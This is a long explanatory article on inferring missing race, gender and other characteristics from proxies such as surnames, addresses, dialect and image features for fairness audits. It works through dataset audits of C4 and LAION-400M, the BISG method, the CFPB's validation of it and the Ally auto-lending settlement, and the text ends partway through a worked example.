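# Surnames, dialect and visible features as stand-ins for unlabelled social characteristics in fairness analysis

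## What stands in for a missing identity label, and why labels are missing

Fairness analysis studies whether a system, such as a credit model or a content filter, treats social groups differently. The usual method is to sort people by group and compare what happens to each group. A lender that wants to know whether it treats Black and White applicants alike would compare their approval rates. Often it cannot, because its files include each applicant's income, debts, name and address but not race. In the United States, surnames and addresses both carry some information about race, so an analyst can use them to estimate who belongs to which group. A proxy signal is a feature in the data, such as a surname, that an analyst uses in place of an unrecorded social characteristic. Dialect can serve as a proxy in written text, as can skin tone or clothing in photographs.

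### Why the labels are missing

The lender's files lack race partly because of the law. US rules require mortgage lenders to ask applicants about race and all but forbid other lenders to do so, according to finance staff interviewed for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020). The study draws on interviews with 38 people at 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost every participant described getting demographic data as a serious obstacle. Nearly all the companies that collected their own data had gender and age, and used them to look for bias. Few participants outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance had data on race, and most of those without it did not try to test for racial bias.

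European privacy law explains much of that pattern, even at American firms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets stricter conditions for "special" categories of data, which include race and religion but not gender or age. Few participants read this as an outright ban, but their legal teams preferred to avoid the risk. The legal teams were also wary of inferring race, since a company might have to disclose its guesses to any user who asked for their data.

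Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which entered into force in July 2026, providers of high-risk systems may now exceptionally process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the conditions that synthetic or anonymised data would not be sufficient and that the provider deletes the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The article extends a similar permission to other AI systems but creates no duty to test for bias, so companies can still choose not to collect the data.

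Some companies have reason to prefer not to have these labels. Interview participants feared that finding discrimination without a plan to fix it would give evidence to a future plaintiff. One described a financial institution that could lawfully run an optional survey but got very few replies. A better response might have increased its liability, so it used the few replies it had only to check labels it had inferred from other sources.

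People also decline to answer. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide for the Center for Democracy & Technology, reports that response rates to voluntary questions tend to be low, and that some communities decline or misreport more than others, probably because earlier data collection harmed them. The lender therefore cannot safely restrict its analysis to the applicants who answered, since they may differ from the rest in ways that matter to the analysis. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) describes incomplete data as normal in fairness audits, though it gives no figures, and also warns that data can be missing more often for some groups than for others.

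Data scraped from the web lacks identity labels because the people collecting it had no one to ask. A photograph comes with a caption and a web address, but no statement from the person in it about their race, religion or disability. Researchers can ask when they build an image collection from consenting, paid participants. Labels can also be missing because the people who gathered the data did not foresee that anyone would need them, as Gupta, Cotter and colleagues observed in *Proxy Fairness* (2018).

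### Identity, perception and traits

Before choosing a signal, an analyst must decide what the missing label would have meant. "Black" in a dataset can record how a person identifies or how others see them. Some analysts who write about race are interested in a physical or linguistic trait instead.

Self-reported identity is the group a person says they belong to. Partnership on AI (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidelines on demographic data, puts the right to self-identification first among its principles. The lender's question is about this kind of label. Mortgage applicants can state their own race, so a lender that wants comparable figures for its car loans needs to estimate what those borrowers would have stated. For the same reason, researchers usually use self-reports as the reference label against which they check a proxy.

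Self-reported labels contain errors. In *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of fairness work at Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) point out that users skip the question, pick an option at random or mistype. Companies also change the answers. Bogen cites LinkedIn's notice that it may file a member who writes "Korean" under "East Asian". Still, Bakalar and colleagues expect inferred labels to contain orders of magnitude more errors.

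Perceived identity is the group a human or machine observer assigns a person to. Airbnb needed this information to examine whether hosts accepted guests of different races equally often. A host who turns guests away because of race acts on the race the host perceives, so a guest who identifies as Black but whom hosts take for White will be treated as White. Airbnb therefore worked with an outside partner that recorded the perceived race of a sample of users. Observers' labels can differ greatly from people's own, and Bogen cites healthcare research in which the two disagreed in up to 66% of cases.

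Some official data mix two measurements of race, self-identification and an observer's perception, in a single column. US employers report the race of their workforce to the federal government, and when an employee declines to self-identify, the employer enters the race an observer perceives.

A trait matters in its own right when the system responds to it. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that analyse faces, they sorted the faces by dermatological skin type, which was a better label for that purpose than self-reported race would have been. According to Bogen, they chose it because appearance varies widely within any racial category, racial categories change between countries and over time, and manufacturers have long calibrated cameras with skin tone in mind.

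Auditors face a similar choice with dialect. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, note that dialect may be the most relevant feature when auditing software that flags toxic comments, while a legal audit could require race. Such software receives only the text of a comment. If an analyst finds that it flags one dialect more often than another, that is a sound result about dialect. To draw a conclusion about Black users, the analyst must also know who writes in that dialect and who does not.

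### How wrong labels change the measured gap

The measured gap is the difference in an outcome between two groups, as computed from the available labels. How far it departs from the real difference depends on the proxy's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the people the proxy places in a group who belong to it. Recall is the share of the group's members whom the proxy places in it.

An invented example shows why an analyst should work out both for each group. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, 900 White and 100 Black, and estimates race from surname and postcode with these results:

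| | Proxy label: Black | Proxy label: White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| White applicants | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The proxy is right for 915 people out of 1,000, or 91.5%, only slightly better than the 90% it would get by labelling everyone White. For White applicants, precision and recall are both about 95%. For Black applicants, recall is 60% and precision is 57%, because 45 of the 105 people labelled Black are White. The proxy mislabels only one White applicant in twenty, but precision for Black applicants is low because White applicants far outnumber them. With 500 people in each group and the same error rates, it would be 92%.

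Now let the lender approve 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a real gap of 20 points. Assume also that within each race the proxy's mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan. Among the 105 people with the label "Black", the lender approves 36 of the 60 who are Black and 36 of the 45 who are White, which makes 69%. Among the 895 with the label "White" it approves 79%. The measured gap is 10.5 points, about half the real one. Under this assumption the shrinkage follows a simple rule:

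measured gap = real gap × (precision for group 1 + precision for group 2 − 1)

The gap here shrinks to 20 × (0.571 + 0.955 − 1), or 10.5. A perfect proxy would leave the gap unchanged, and one that sorts people at random would reduce it to zero.

Wrong labels also make corrections for unfairness less effective. Gupta and colleagues, a team at Google, wanted a model that recommended local businesses to include small, medium and large ones in the right proportions. As a test, they set the true sizes aside, grouped the businesses by how many photographs users had uploaded, and corrected the model for those groups instead. The average error across the true size classes fell from 9.3 percentage points to 6.6, compared with 0.3 when they used the true sizes. The proxy therefore gave less than a third of the improvement that the true sizes did, and Gupta and colleagues caution that badly chosen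 proxy groups can make fairness worse.

### Two senses of "proxy"

In the literature on discrimination, "proxy" usually means a variable through which a system can discriminate. For example, a credit model that has no access to race may still rely on postcode, and because postcode tracks race, the model can end up sorting applicants by race. Fairness measurement instead uses proxies to find out whether a system discriminates.

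Postcode can be both. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) and *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) separate the two senses by distinguishing a feature that could predict group membership from one that a model uses in its decisions. The later paper calls the first proxy capacity and the second proxy use. In a simple linear model, the size of a feature's coefficient indicates how much the model uses it. Surnames that are in the lender's files but not in the credit model have proxy capacity without proxy use, which makes them useful for an audit. Bogen notes that policymakers expect developers to look for features closely correlated with protected characteristics and remove them from automated decisions, and that the same features may then be used to measure disparities. A lender should therefore remove such a feature from the model but keep it in its files.

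Problems arise when the proxy and the model use the same feature. Suppose the credit model in the invented example does use postcode, and gives higher scores to people from mostly White areas. The 40 Black applicants with the label "White" live in such areas, and the lender approves 36 of them, against 24 of the other 60. The 45 White applicants with the label "Black" live in mostly Black areas, and the lender approves 27 of them, against 693 of the remaining 855. Overall it still approves 60% of Black and 80% of White applicants, but the approval rates by proxy label are now 49% and 81%, a measured gap of about 33 points. The proxy has the same precision and recall as before, but now exaggerates the gap instead of halving it. The lender therefore cannot tell from precision and recall alone how far off its figure is, or in which direction. Bakalar and colleagues left open the question of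 how such correlated errors affect fairness measurements in practice.

Instead of labelling individuals, the lender can compare approval rates between mostly Black and mostly White postcodes and report the result as a difference between places. According to Bogen, Twitter's researchers took this approach when they studied how the platform ranked posts. They used the racial make-up of counties and presented their results in terms of population shares, without presuming any user's race. A claim about places is safer because it is narrower, but it leaves open how the lender treats Black applicants who live among White neighbours.

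### Signals that several groups share, and characteristics without a signal

Most proxy signals point to more than one group. Bogen gives the example of a surname and postcode that together suggest a 73% chance that a person is White, 22% Black, 4% Asian or Pacific Islander and 1% Hispanic. If an analyst assigns each person to the most likely group, about 22 of every 100 applicants with that surname and postcode will be Black applicants whose loan outcomes are counted as those of White applicants. The analyst can instead keep the probabilities and count each applicant partly in every group, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's research and enforcement staff did at the time of Bogen's guide. This preserves the uncertainty but does not identify which applicants are Black. Better data can reduce the uncertainty, though Bogen finds mixed evidence on whether extra features improve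 accuracy enough to justify using them.

Other characteristics, such as sexual orientation, gender identity and some disabilities, may not show in a name, an address or a face, which can leave an analyst with nothing to estimate from. An analyst who guesses anyway relies on stereotypes. Bogen warns that a correct guess can expose someone who had chosen to stay private, that a wrong one can still stigmatize them, and that either can put a person in danger in places that outlaw the identity. Some characteristics do have partial signals. For example, a company can check whether people who switch on accessibility features have more trouble with its app, as long as it does not assume that all of them are disabled, but the check will miss disabled users who leave those features off.

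Where no proxy exists, a ban on discrimination may go unenforced. One finance manager told Andrus and colleagues that regulators do not enforce the ban on discriminating by sexuality because they know how hard it is to obtain that data on customers.

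## Looking for signs of identity in C4 and LAION-400M

Unlike a lender's files, the web text and images that developers use to train AI models don't come with one record per person. A web page may mention twenty people or none, so an analyst has to find the people before asking which groups they belong to. Díaz, Dev and colleagues at Google Research set out a procedure for this in *SoUnD Framework* (2023). They tried it on two public datasets and published an extended version in 2024.

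C4 is a collection of English text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION-400M contains about 400 million images from the same archive, each paired with its alt-text, the short description a website attaches to an image. Developers use LAION-400M mainly to train models that connect images with words, including image generators.

### Who is in the data, what is in it, and how the two are associated

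The analyst first checks whether people appear in the data at all, for example by searching for faces or email addresses, and then looks for signs of the groups they belong to. Next, the analyst identifies what else the data contain, such as topics, offensive language and sexual or violent images, and where and when the material was published. The last step combines the two, for example by counting how often the word "Muslim" appears near violent content. This gives some indication of how Muslims are portrayed, whereas a count of the word alone measures only presence. Running every combination would produce too many results to use, so Díaz and colleagues recommend starting with general questions and narrowing down.

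They list six signals of social characteristics. Some are words that an analyst can count directly, while others exist only as labels that a program called a classifier assigns.

| Signal | Where it comes from | What the analyst needs | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity terms, such as "woman" or "Muslim" | The text itself | A list of terms | Low |
| Pronouns | The text itself | A list of pronouns | Low |
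| Hateful terms | The text itself | A list of terms | Low |
| Dialect | A classifier | A dialect classifier (none was comprehensive) | High |
| Perceived identity in images | A classifier | Classifiers for traits such as perceived gender | Low |
| Hateful symbols in images | A classifier | A symbol classifier (none was reliable) | Not yet possible |

The distinction matters because a classifier's errors enter the count. Suppose a collection shows equal numbers of men and women, and a classifier mistakes one woman in ten for a man but makes no mistakes about men. The analyst will then report 45 women for every 55 men. Nearly all the image analyses depend on classifiers. "Low" effort in the table means only that tools are available. Díaz and colleagues cite earlier audits that found serious limitations in classifiers for gender and age, but give no error rates for the classifiers in their own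 examples, so readers cannot correct the results for those errors.

### Gender and age in C4

For their worked examples, Díaz and colleagues imagined developers who want to adapt an existing dataset for training. In the 2024 version, they counted about 80 million male pronouns in C4 and just under 50 million female ones. They could not count nonbinary pronouns because they had no reliable way to tell singular "they" from plural, but they expected very few. They also ran a topic classifier on documents containing gender terms. Books and history came first for both "woman" and "man", followed by entertainment for "woman" and religion for "man".

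The proposed remedies for the pronoun imbalance were to duplicate passages with the pronouns swapped and to take more text from sources that cover topics more evenly. Developers with fewer resources could document the imbalance and test the finished model for it. However, the figures are counts of mentions rather than people, so a long biography of one man can add hundreds of instances of "he".

Terms for old age occurred about 110,000 times, a tiny number beside some 130 million gendered pronouns. The words and topics found with them were these:

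| Term | Most associated words | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | anti-aging, wrinkles, collagen, elasticity, age-related | Medical literature, skin care, face care, anti-ageing, nutrition |
| Old age | age-related, middle-aged, degeneration, dementia, ripe | Medical literature, books, health conditions, history, retirement |
| Elderly | dementia, ageing, older, Alzheimer, frail | Medical literature, retirement, assisted living, geriatrics, health conditions |

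Díaz and colleagues concluded that C4 contains little text about older people and that this text is skewed. Deleting the negative passages would be easy but would leave even less. They suggested collecting or generating more text about older people, ideally while training models on different mixtures to see what changes. They also suggested testing the finished model for the same associations and, depending on the results, warning users or ruling out certain uses. In the 2024 version, they are a little more open to deletion, at least for specific words such as "frail".

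### Queer identity terms in LAION-400M

The team searched LAION-400M for terms such as "lesbian" and "transgender". They ran the topic classifier on the text and used a second classifier to estimate whether each picture showed sexual content. The three main topics for "lesbian" were all pornographic. Pornography was also among the top three for "gay" and "bisexual", while "transgender" appeared mostly with LGBT topics, social issues and discrimination.

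Díaz and colleagues proposed filtering out sexual content because few image generators need to produce it and much of it reached the web without the sex workers' consent. Filtering might remove nearly half the occurrences of some identity terms, and developers might then have to rebalance the dataset. Alternatively, they could keep the text and tag the sexual content, so that a model can still recognise it but produces less of it.

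The team also searched for "heterosexuality", and its top three topics were all pornographic too. The search finds only captions whose writers had a reason to use the word, and people who caption wedding photographs do not write "heterosexual". The result therefore does not show that straight people appear in LAION-400M mainly in pornography. The same caution applies to "lesbian", because the search misses a family snapshot of two mothers captioned with their first names.

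### People whom no term names

Counting identity terms finds only the people whom a writer has named as members of a group. Often these people are not typical of the group, which distorts the measured associations between the group and topics such as illness. Suppose that 20 of 100 articles about people over 75 concern illness, and that the word "elderly" appears in all 20 of those and in 10 of the other 80. A search for "elderly" returns 30 articles, two-thirds of them about illness, when the true share is one-fifth. The share is inflated because recall is 100% for the articles about illness and 12.5% for the rest.

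The C4 result is therefore good evidence about the word "elderly", which a model trained on C4 may well learn to associate with dementia. It is much weaker evidence about how C4 portrays old people.

Race terms show a similar pattern. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied sentences from Common Crawl that mention racial groups. More than 20% of the sentences about white people described them negatively, a much higher share than for other groups. "Supremacist" was also among the words most associated with "white". A likely reason for both findings is that writers seldom mention that someone is white unless race is the subject.

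Keyword lists also produce false hits. "Blind" can turn up in "blind date", "Asian" in "Asian cuisine", and "Christian" as a photographer's first name. Udagawa and colleagues, at IBM, trained a classifier to decide whether each of 97 keywords referred to a person in the intended sense. This makes the signal inferred rather than direct, and the inference has errors of its own. The classifier's agreement with the larger model that had labelled its training sentences was about 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a small manual check, human annotators agreed with one another and with the models at similar levels, between 0.56 and 0.70.

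Searching for pronouns finds many people whom no identity term describes, but not all. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had language models write 9,600 stories about workers whose gender was stated in the prompt, which gave them a reference label. In 15.9% of the stories, the worker spoke in the first person and no gendered pronoun appeared. A classifier that used names and titles as well as pronouns matched the stated gender in 90.5% of all the stories, found no gender in 4.0% and found the wrong one in 5.5%.

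Researchers can also identify unlabelled people by looking up their names. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) combined word lists with a program that recognises personal names, then searched for the names in Wikidata, a public database, to obtain each person's gender and country of birth. This can identify a politician as a woman in a text that never says so, but it works only for people prominent enough to have an entry. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), which used a similar method with other databases, found that those databases held more men than women and more Westerners than people from postcolonial countries.

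Stranisci and colleagues also provide evidence that content classifiers can make different errors for different groups. They tested filters that developers use to remove harmful text before training, and "guardrail" models that screen text when a system is in use. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the guardrail Qwen3Guard marked 68.3% of those mentioning transgender people as unsafe or controversial, against 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. An analyst who used such systems to measure how often a group appears beside harmful content would partly be measuring the systems' bias.

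### Why lists and classifiers must be local

Díaz and colleagues deliberately give no standard list of identities, because the categories and their signs differ between places and change over time. Hispanic surnames, for example, are common in both Latin America and the Philippines, and a list of disability terms from thirty years ago would differ from one drawn up today. Gender presentation also varies between cultures, and image classifiers trained mostly on Western pictures are less accurate on pictures from elsewhere.

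A list of identity terms translated from English can miss words that have no close English equivalent. The list in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) includes such words as "mocro", slang for a person of Moroccan descent, and "allochtoon", a term for someone of foreign origin. Choosing the categories sometimes takes local knowledge too. Researchers consulted surveys and experts to choose the twelve identities in *HebID* (2025), a dataset of Israeli politicians' Facebook posts.

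Indirect cues also need local checking. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) drew 140 candidate cues, such as having a beard, from a database of everyday associations, and only 60 passed validation. It used annotators recruited in India for the caste cues, which people elsewhere were unlikely to recognise.

A list must also suit the documents. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes a list of ethnicity terms for judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers added groups that often appear before the court, such as Roma and Chechens. They left out nationality adjectives, which would have placed about half the documents in the minority group because nearly every judgment names the state involved. The final list matched 136 of 1,000 test documents, compared with 59 for a stricter method that required a program to recognise the term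 as a named entity. Their gender list matched 931, which left only 69 documents for comparison.

### Labelling the people in the pictures

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) deals with unnamed people better than any other recent audit. The researchers judged the captions too uninformative to rely on, so they looked for people in the images instead. After discarding figures too small to classify, they had nearly 200 million left. Classifiers assigned each a perceived gender and a perceived race or ethnicity, or the label "unclear".

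Two annotators checked the labels on 648 images. For race and ethnicity, the average kappa between an annotator and the classifier was 0.638, almost as high as the 0.654 between the two annotators. Much of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the idea of perceived race, since observers disagree about it. The classifier never confused men with women in this check, but it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

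About 42% of the people pictured were men and 35% were women. The race or ethnicity of more than half was unclear, and about 28% appeared White, about four times as many as appeared Black. Girrbach and colleagues also selected images with any of 63 crime-related words in their captions. Compared with the whole dataset, the share of men in these images was 57% higher, that of people perceived as Black 51% higher, and that of people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% higher. The shares of people perceived as White and East Asian were both 22% lower.

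This approach counts people whether or not the caption mentions their group, which removes the main weakness of identity terms. It still uses word lists, however, and the crime list includes "battery", which in a web caption may well mean a phone battery. The team also used captions with ethnic or national keywords to find training images for the race classifier, so the classifier learned from people whose background a caption had suggested. If it relies on clothing and setting, as the gender classifier sometimes does, it may be more likely to label a man in a desert war scene as Middle Eastern, which would inflate the association between that label and crime words.

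Díaz and colleagues left open which imbalances in a dataset lead to harm in the models trained on it. Girrbach and colleagues began to address this question using more than 2,000 words for social categories, such as "sailor". For each word, they compared the share of women in the images captioned with it with how strongly CLIP, a model that matches images to text, associated the word with women or men. The imbalance in the data accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias, depending on the test images, and about 64% of the variation for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few images paired these words with people who did not appear White.

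## Race estimated from surname and address in US lending

Lenders know who their customers are but usually don't know their race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, national origin and sex. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally bans them from asking about these characteristics outside home mortgages.

The ban on asking borrowers their race keeps that information from loan officers, but it also leaves car lenders and their federal supervisor, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), unable to compare the prices that Black and White customers pay. For years, examiners and lenders mostly relied on one signal at a time to infer race or ethnicity. They might count a borrower as a minority if most residents of the borrower's area were minorities, or as Hispanic if the borrower's surname was on a Census list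 of Spanish surnames.

In 2009, Marc Elliott and colleagues published Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that estimates race from surname and address. They had tested it on members of a health plan. CFPB staff adopted it for loans other than mortgages, and the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how they applied it.

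### Combining surname and address

BISG needs two public tables. One, from the 2000 Census, lists 151,671 surnames and the share of people with each surname who belong to each of six groups: Hispanic, White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. Hispanic people of any race are counted only as Hispanic. The other gives the number of adults from each group in every census block group, a small cluster of city blocks.

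Write r for a racial group, s for a surname and g for a place. The surname table supplies P(r | s), the probability that a person with surname s belongs to group r. Bayes' theorem shows how to update that probability once the address is known:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / P(g | s)

The term P(g | r, s) is the share of, say, all Black Smiths who live in one particular place, and neither table gives it. BISG replaces it with P(g | r), the share of all Black adults who live there. This assumes that within a racial group, people with different surnames are spread across the country in the same way. The bottom term is the same for every group, so the analyst can leave it out and rescale the results to add up to 100%:

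P(r | s, g) is proportional to P(r | s) × P(g | r)

Smith, the most common surname in the 2000 Census, is a good test because large numbers of both White and Black Americans have it. Two invented neighbourhoods have 1,000 adults each. Oakfield has 850 White, 50 Black, 70 Hispanic and 30 Asian residents, and Riverside has 250 White, 650 Black, 80 Hispanic and 20 Asian residents. Dividing each number by that group's national size gives P(g | r), shown here per million.

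| Group | Share of all Smiths | Per million of the group, in Oakfield | Result for a Smith in Oakfield | Per million of the group, in Riverside | Result for a Smith in Riverside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 5.40 | 89.8% | 1.59 | 18.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 1.82 | 9.2% | 23.67 | 81.3% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 2.10 | 0.7% | 2.40 | 0.6% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 2.52 | 0.2% | 1.68 | 0.1% |

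For Riverside, the Black product is 0.2222 × 23.67, or 5.26, and the White product is 0.7335 × 1.59, or 1.16. Two other groups add a combined 0.04. The last two have no residents in either neighbourhood, so the formula gives them a probability of zero. The total is 6.47, which makes the estimated probability of being Black 81%. The formula therefore estimates that a person with this surname is probably Black in Riverside but almost certainly White in the other neighbourhood.

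The formula uses the share of each group that lives in a place, not the racial make-up of the place. The surname shares already reflect that there are far more White than Black Americans, and using the neighbourhood's make-up would count that twice. The results can look odd, as in an example from Baines and Courchane's *Fair Lending* (2014) of a person named Johnson in a real census tract in Washington, DC. Nationwide, 62% of Johnsons are White and 34% are Black, and the tract's adults are 49% White and 18% Black. BISG nevertheless makes this Johnson 51% likely to be Black and 43% likely to be White, because a Black American is more than twice as likely as a White American to live in that tract, which outweighs the White majority among Johnsons.

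Adding the first name gives BIFSG, which multiplies in one more term:

P(r | f, s, g) is proportional to P(r | s) × P(g | r) × P(f | r)

Here P(f | r) is the share of group r with first name f. Suppose a first name is four times as common among Black Americans as in every other group. A Smith in Oakfield with that name has a 29% chance of being Black, up from 9%. The extra term also assumes that, within a racial group, first names are unrelated to surnames and addresses. Parents' choice of first name may well depend on their class, religion or where they live.

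### Relatives, neighbours and the independence assumption

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. The CFPB notes that this would fail if Black people named Jones preferred a certain neighbourhood more than other Black people and other Joneses did. Such clustering is likely because relatives often share a surname and live near one another. If BISG gives each of eleven Smiths in a neighbourhood a 9% chance of being Black, the estimated total is about one Black person. But if five of them belong to one Black family, the true share is at least 45%.

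Broad racial categories cause a similar problem. "Asian" covers people of Vietnamese, Indian and Korean descent, who have different surnames and have often settled in different places. The error matters little when a surname points strongly to one group, but it matters more when several groups share the surname and the estimate depends mostly on the address.

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) report in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* that Greengard and Gelman analysed the bias this assumption introduces. Greengard and Gelman's correction uses state voter files, which show how many people with each surname live in each place. In Oakfield, such a file could show more Smiths than the neighbourhood's racial make-up would predict, but the count alone would not show the race of the extra Smiths.

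### Rare names, married names and mixed ancestry

The Census surname table includes only names with at least 100 holders, which leaves out about 10% of the population. The CFPB dropped borrowers with unlisted names from its analysis. Dropping them is harmless only if lenders treat people with rare surnames much like everyone else of the same race. Elliott and colleagues kept them and gave them the average racial make-up of all people with unlisted names. For a double surname such as Smith-Jones, the CFPB used the first part if it was on the list and otherwise tried the second.

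People who change their surname at marriage are assigned the racial probabilities of the new name. Only 0.4% of people named Smith are Asian American, so the estimate for an Asian American woman who becomes Mrs Smith can be badly wrong. The Census table records people's names at the time of the count, so it already includes women like her, and the estimated totals for each group can still be about right.

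BISG is least accurate for multiracial people. The CFPB tested it on mortgage applicants who had stated their race, 741 of whom had reported more than one. BISG gave 682 of them a probability of less than 10% of being multiracial. Almost no surname or neighbourhood is mostly multiracial, so neither can be used to identify such people. The method did no better for American Indians and Alaska Natives. It rated five applicants as at least 90% likely to belong to that group, and all five had reported being White.

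### The CFPB's test on mortgage applicants

Mortgages allow a direct test of BISG because lenders record the applicant's race. The CFPB began with 216,798 applications from 2011 and 2012. It removed 12%, nearly all because the surname was not on the Census list, and compared BISG's estimates for the other 190,435 with the reported race.

The CFPB estimated the size of each group by adding up applicants' probabilities of belonging to it. This method, called weighting, counts each applicant partly in every group. The alternative, hard assignment, labels everyone above a probability threshold, often 80%, as a member of the group. The CFPB's tables contain enough detail to calculate the precision and recall of an 80% threshold.

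| Group | Reported | Estimated by weighting | Precision at 80% | Recall at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | 97% | 88% |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | 89% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | 87% | 65% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | 85% | 73% |
| Multiracial | 741 | 2,612 | 0 of 3 people | 0% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 431 | 1 of 6 people | 0.4% |

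An analyst who used the 80% threshold would miss six in ten Black applicants. Lowering it to 50% raises recall for Black applicants to 60% but cuts precision to 73%. The CFPB objected to thresholds because they usually undercount minorities and can make real gaps look smaller.

Weighting had the opposite fault and overcounted Black applicants by 20%. The CFPB explained that the Census tables describe the whole population, not the select group who apply for mortgages. In 2010, Black people made up 12% of US adults but only 6% of mortgage applicants. BISG's estimate of the probability that someone is Black is therefore too high for a typical mortgage applicant, even if it is right for a typical resident of the same neighbourhood with the same name. Among applicants with an estimated probability of 50% to 60%, 44% were Black.

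BISG was much better at ranking people. When a Black applicant and a non-Black applicant are picked at random, BISG, which combines surname and address, gives the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time, compared with 90% for address alone and 87% for surname alone. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, surname alone did almost as well as the combination, so adding the address mainly helped to tell Black and White applicants apart.

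In its test, the CFPB checked only whether BISG put people in the right groups. It did not compare the price differences between racial groups calculated from estimated race with those calculated from reported race. That comparison was the relevant one in its case against the car lender Ally, which it had settled nine months before it published the test.

### The case against Ally

Ally was one of the largest US car lenders and bought loans from more than 12,000 dealers. When a customer applied for a loan, Ally set a minimum interest rate, called the buy rate, based on the customer's credit risk. The dealer could add a markup of up to 2.5 percentage points, or up to 2 points on longer loans and for borrowers with the weakest credit. Ally shared the extra revenue with the dealer. Two customers with the same credit risk could therefore pay different rates.

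The CFPB and the Department of Justice examined more than 800,000 loans that Ally bought in the year to March 2012. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), they put the BISG probabilities directly into a statistical model of the markup. The results below are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Group | Extra markup compared with similar White borrowers | Estimated number of borrowers who paid more | Extra interest over the life of the loan |
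|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29 basis points | 100,000 | over $300 |
| Hispanic | 20 basis points | 125,000 | over $200 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 22 basis points | 10,000 | over $200 |

The government's case against Ally rested on disparate impact, as Goodwin's *CFPB and DOJ Enter Into First Joint Fair Lending Consent Order* (2013) explains. Under this legal theory, a policy that harms one group more than another can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm, unless the lender has a legitimate business reason for the policy. Ally's policy was to give dealers discretion over the markup and pay them for using it. The government did not allege that Ally intended to charge minorities more. Ally offered other explanations for the gaps, but the agencies found that it had not shown a business need for the gaps.

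In December 2013 Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB called it the largest settlement the federal government had reached over discrimination in car loans. American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry* reported that the car dealers' trade association immediately questioned the use of a proxy.

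### Did the proxy overstate the harm?

A lenders' trade group commissioned the industry's fullest response, a study by Baines and Courchane, two consultants at Charles River Associates. They repeated the CFPB's test on about 292,000 other mortgage applications and found larger errors. Weighting gave an estimate of 32,415 Black applicants, 41% more than the 23,036 who had reported being Black. With an 80% threshold, recall for Black applicants was 24%, compared with 39% in the CFPB's data.

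They then compared annual interest rates between groups, using only loans that lenders had granted, first with reported race and then with BISG probabilities. The CFPB had not published this test.

| Group | Gap from White borrowers, reported race | Gap from White borrowers, BISG |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.1 basis points | 26.4 basis points |
| Hispanic | 19.0 basis points | 29.7 basis points |
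| Asian | −5.2 basis points | −7.3 basis points |

BISG inflated the Black–White gap by 87%. Random labelling errors would have shrunk the gap, but BISG more often missed Black and Hispanic applicants with high incomes and good credit scores. At a threshold of 80%, it missed nearly all Black applicants in tracts that were less than 10% Black. The borrowers it rated most likely to be Black were therefore poorer and had weaker credit than Black borrowers in general, and lenders charge such borrowers more.

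The two errors also compound, because the agencies estimated harm from both the size of the gap and the number of people affected. Among the loans in this test, BISG overestimated the number of Black borrowers by 59%. Multiplying this estimate by the overstated gap gives a total about three times as large as the one based on reported race.

That multiple does not apply to Ally. Baines and Courchane compared mortgage rates without adjusting for credit scores, while the Ally case concerned only the markup that dealers added to a rate already reflecting credit risk. Car buyers also differ from mortgage borrowers. A government survey that Baines and Courchane cite suggests that in 2012 Black households made up 13.0% of all households, 6.0% of those that financed a new car and 14.4% of those that financed a used one. A serious overcount is therefore plausible for new cars but much less so for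 used ones.

How far BISG misstated Ally's gap depends on why the markups differed. Suppose dealers serve equal numbers of customers in two areas. In the first, 80% of customers are Black and the average markup is 60 basis points. In the second, 20% are Black and the average markup is 30 basis points. The average markup is therefore 30 basis points higher where the Black share is 60 percentage points higher, so a model that uses the probabilities directly, as the CFPB's did, estimates a racial gap of 50 basis points.

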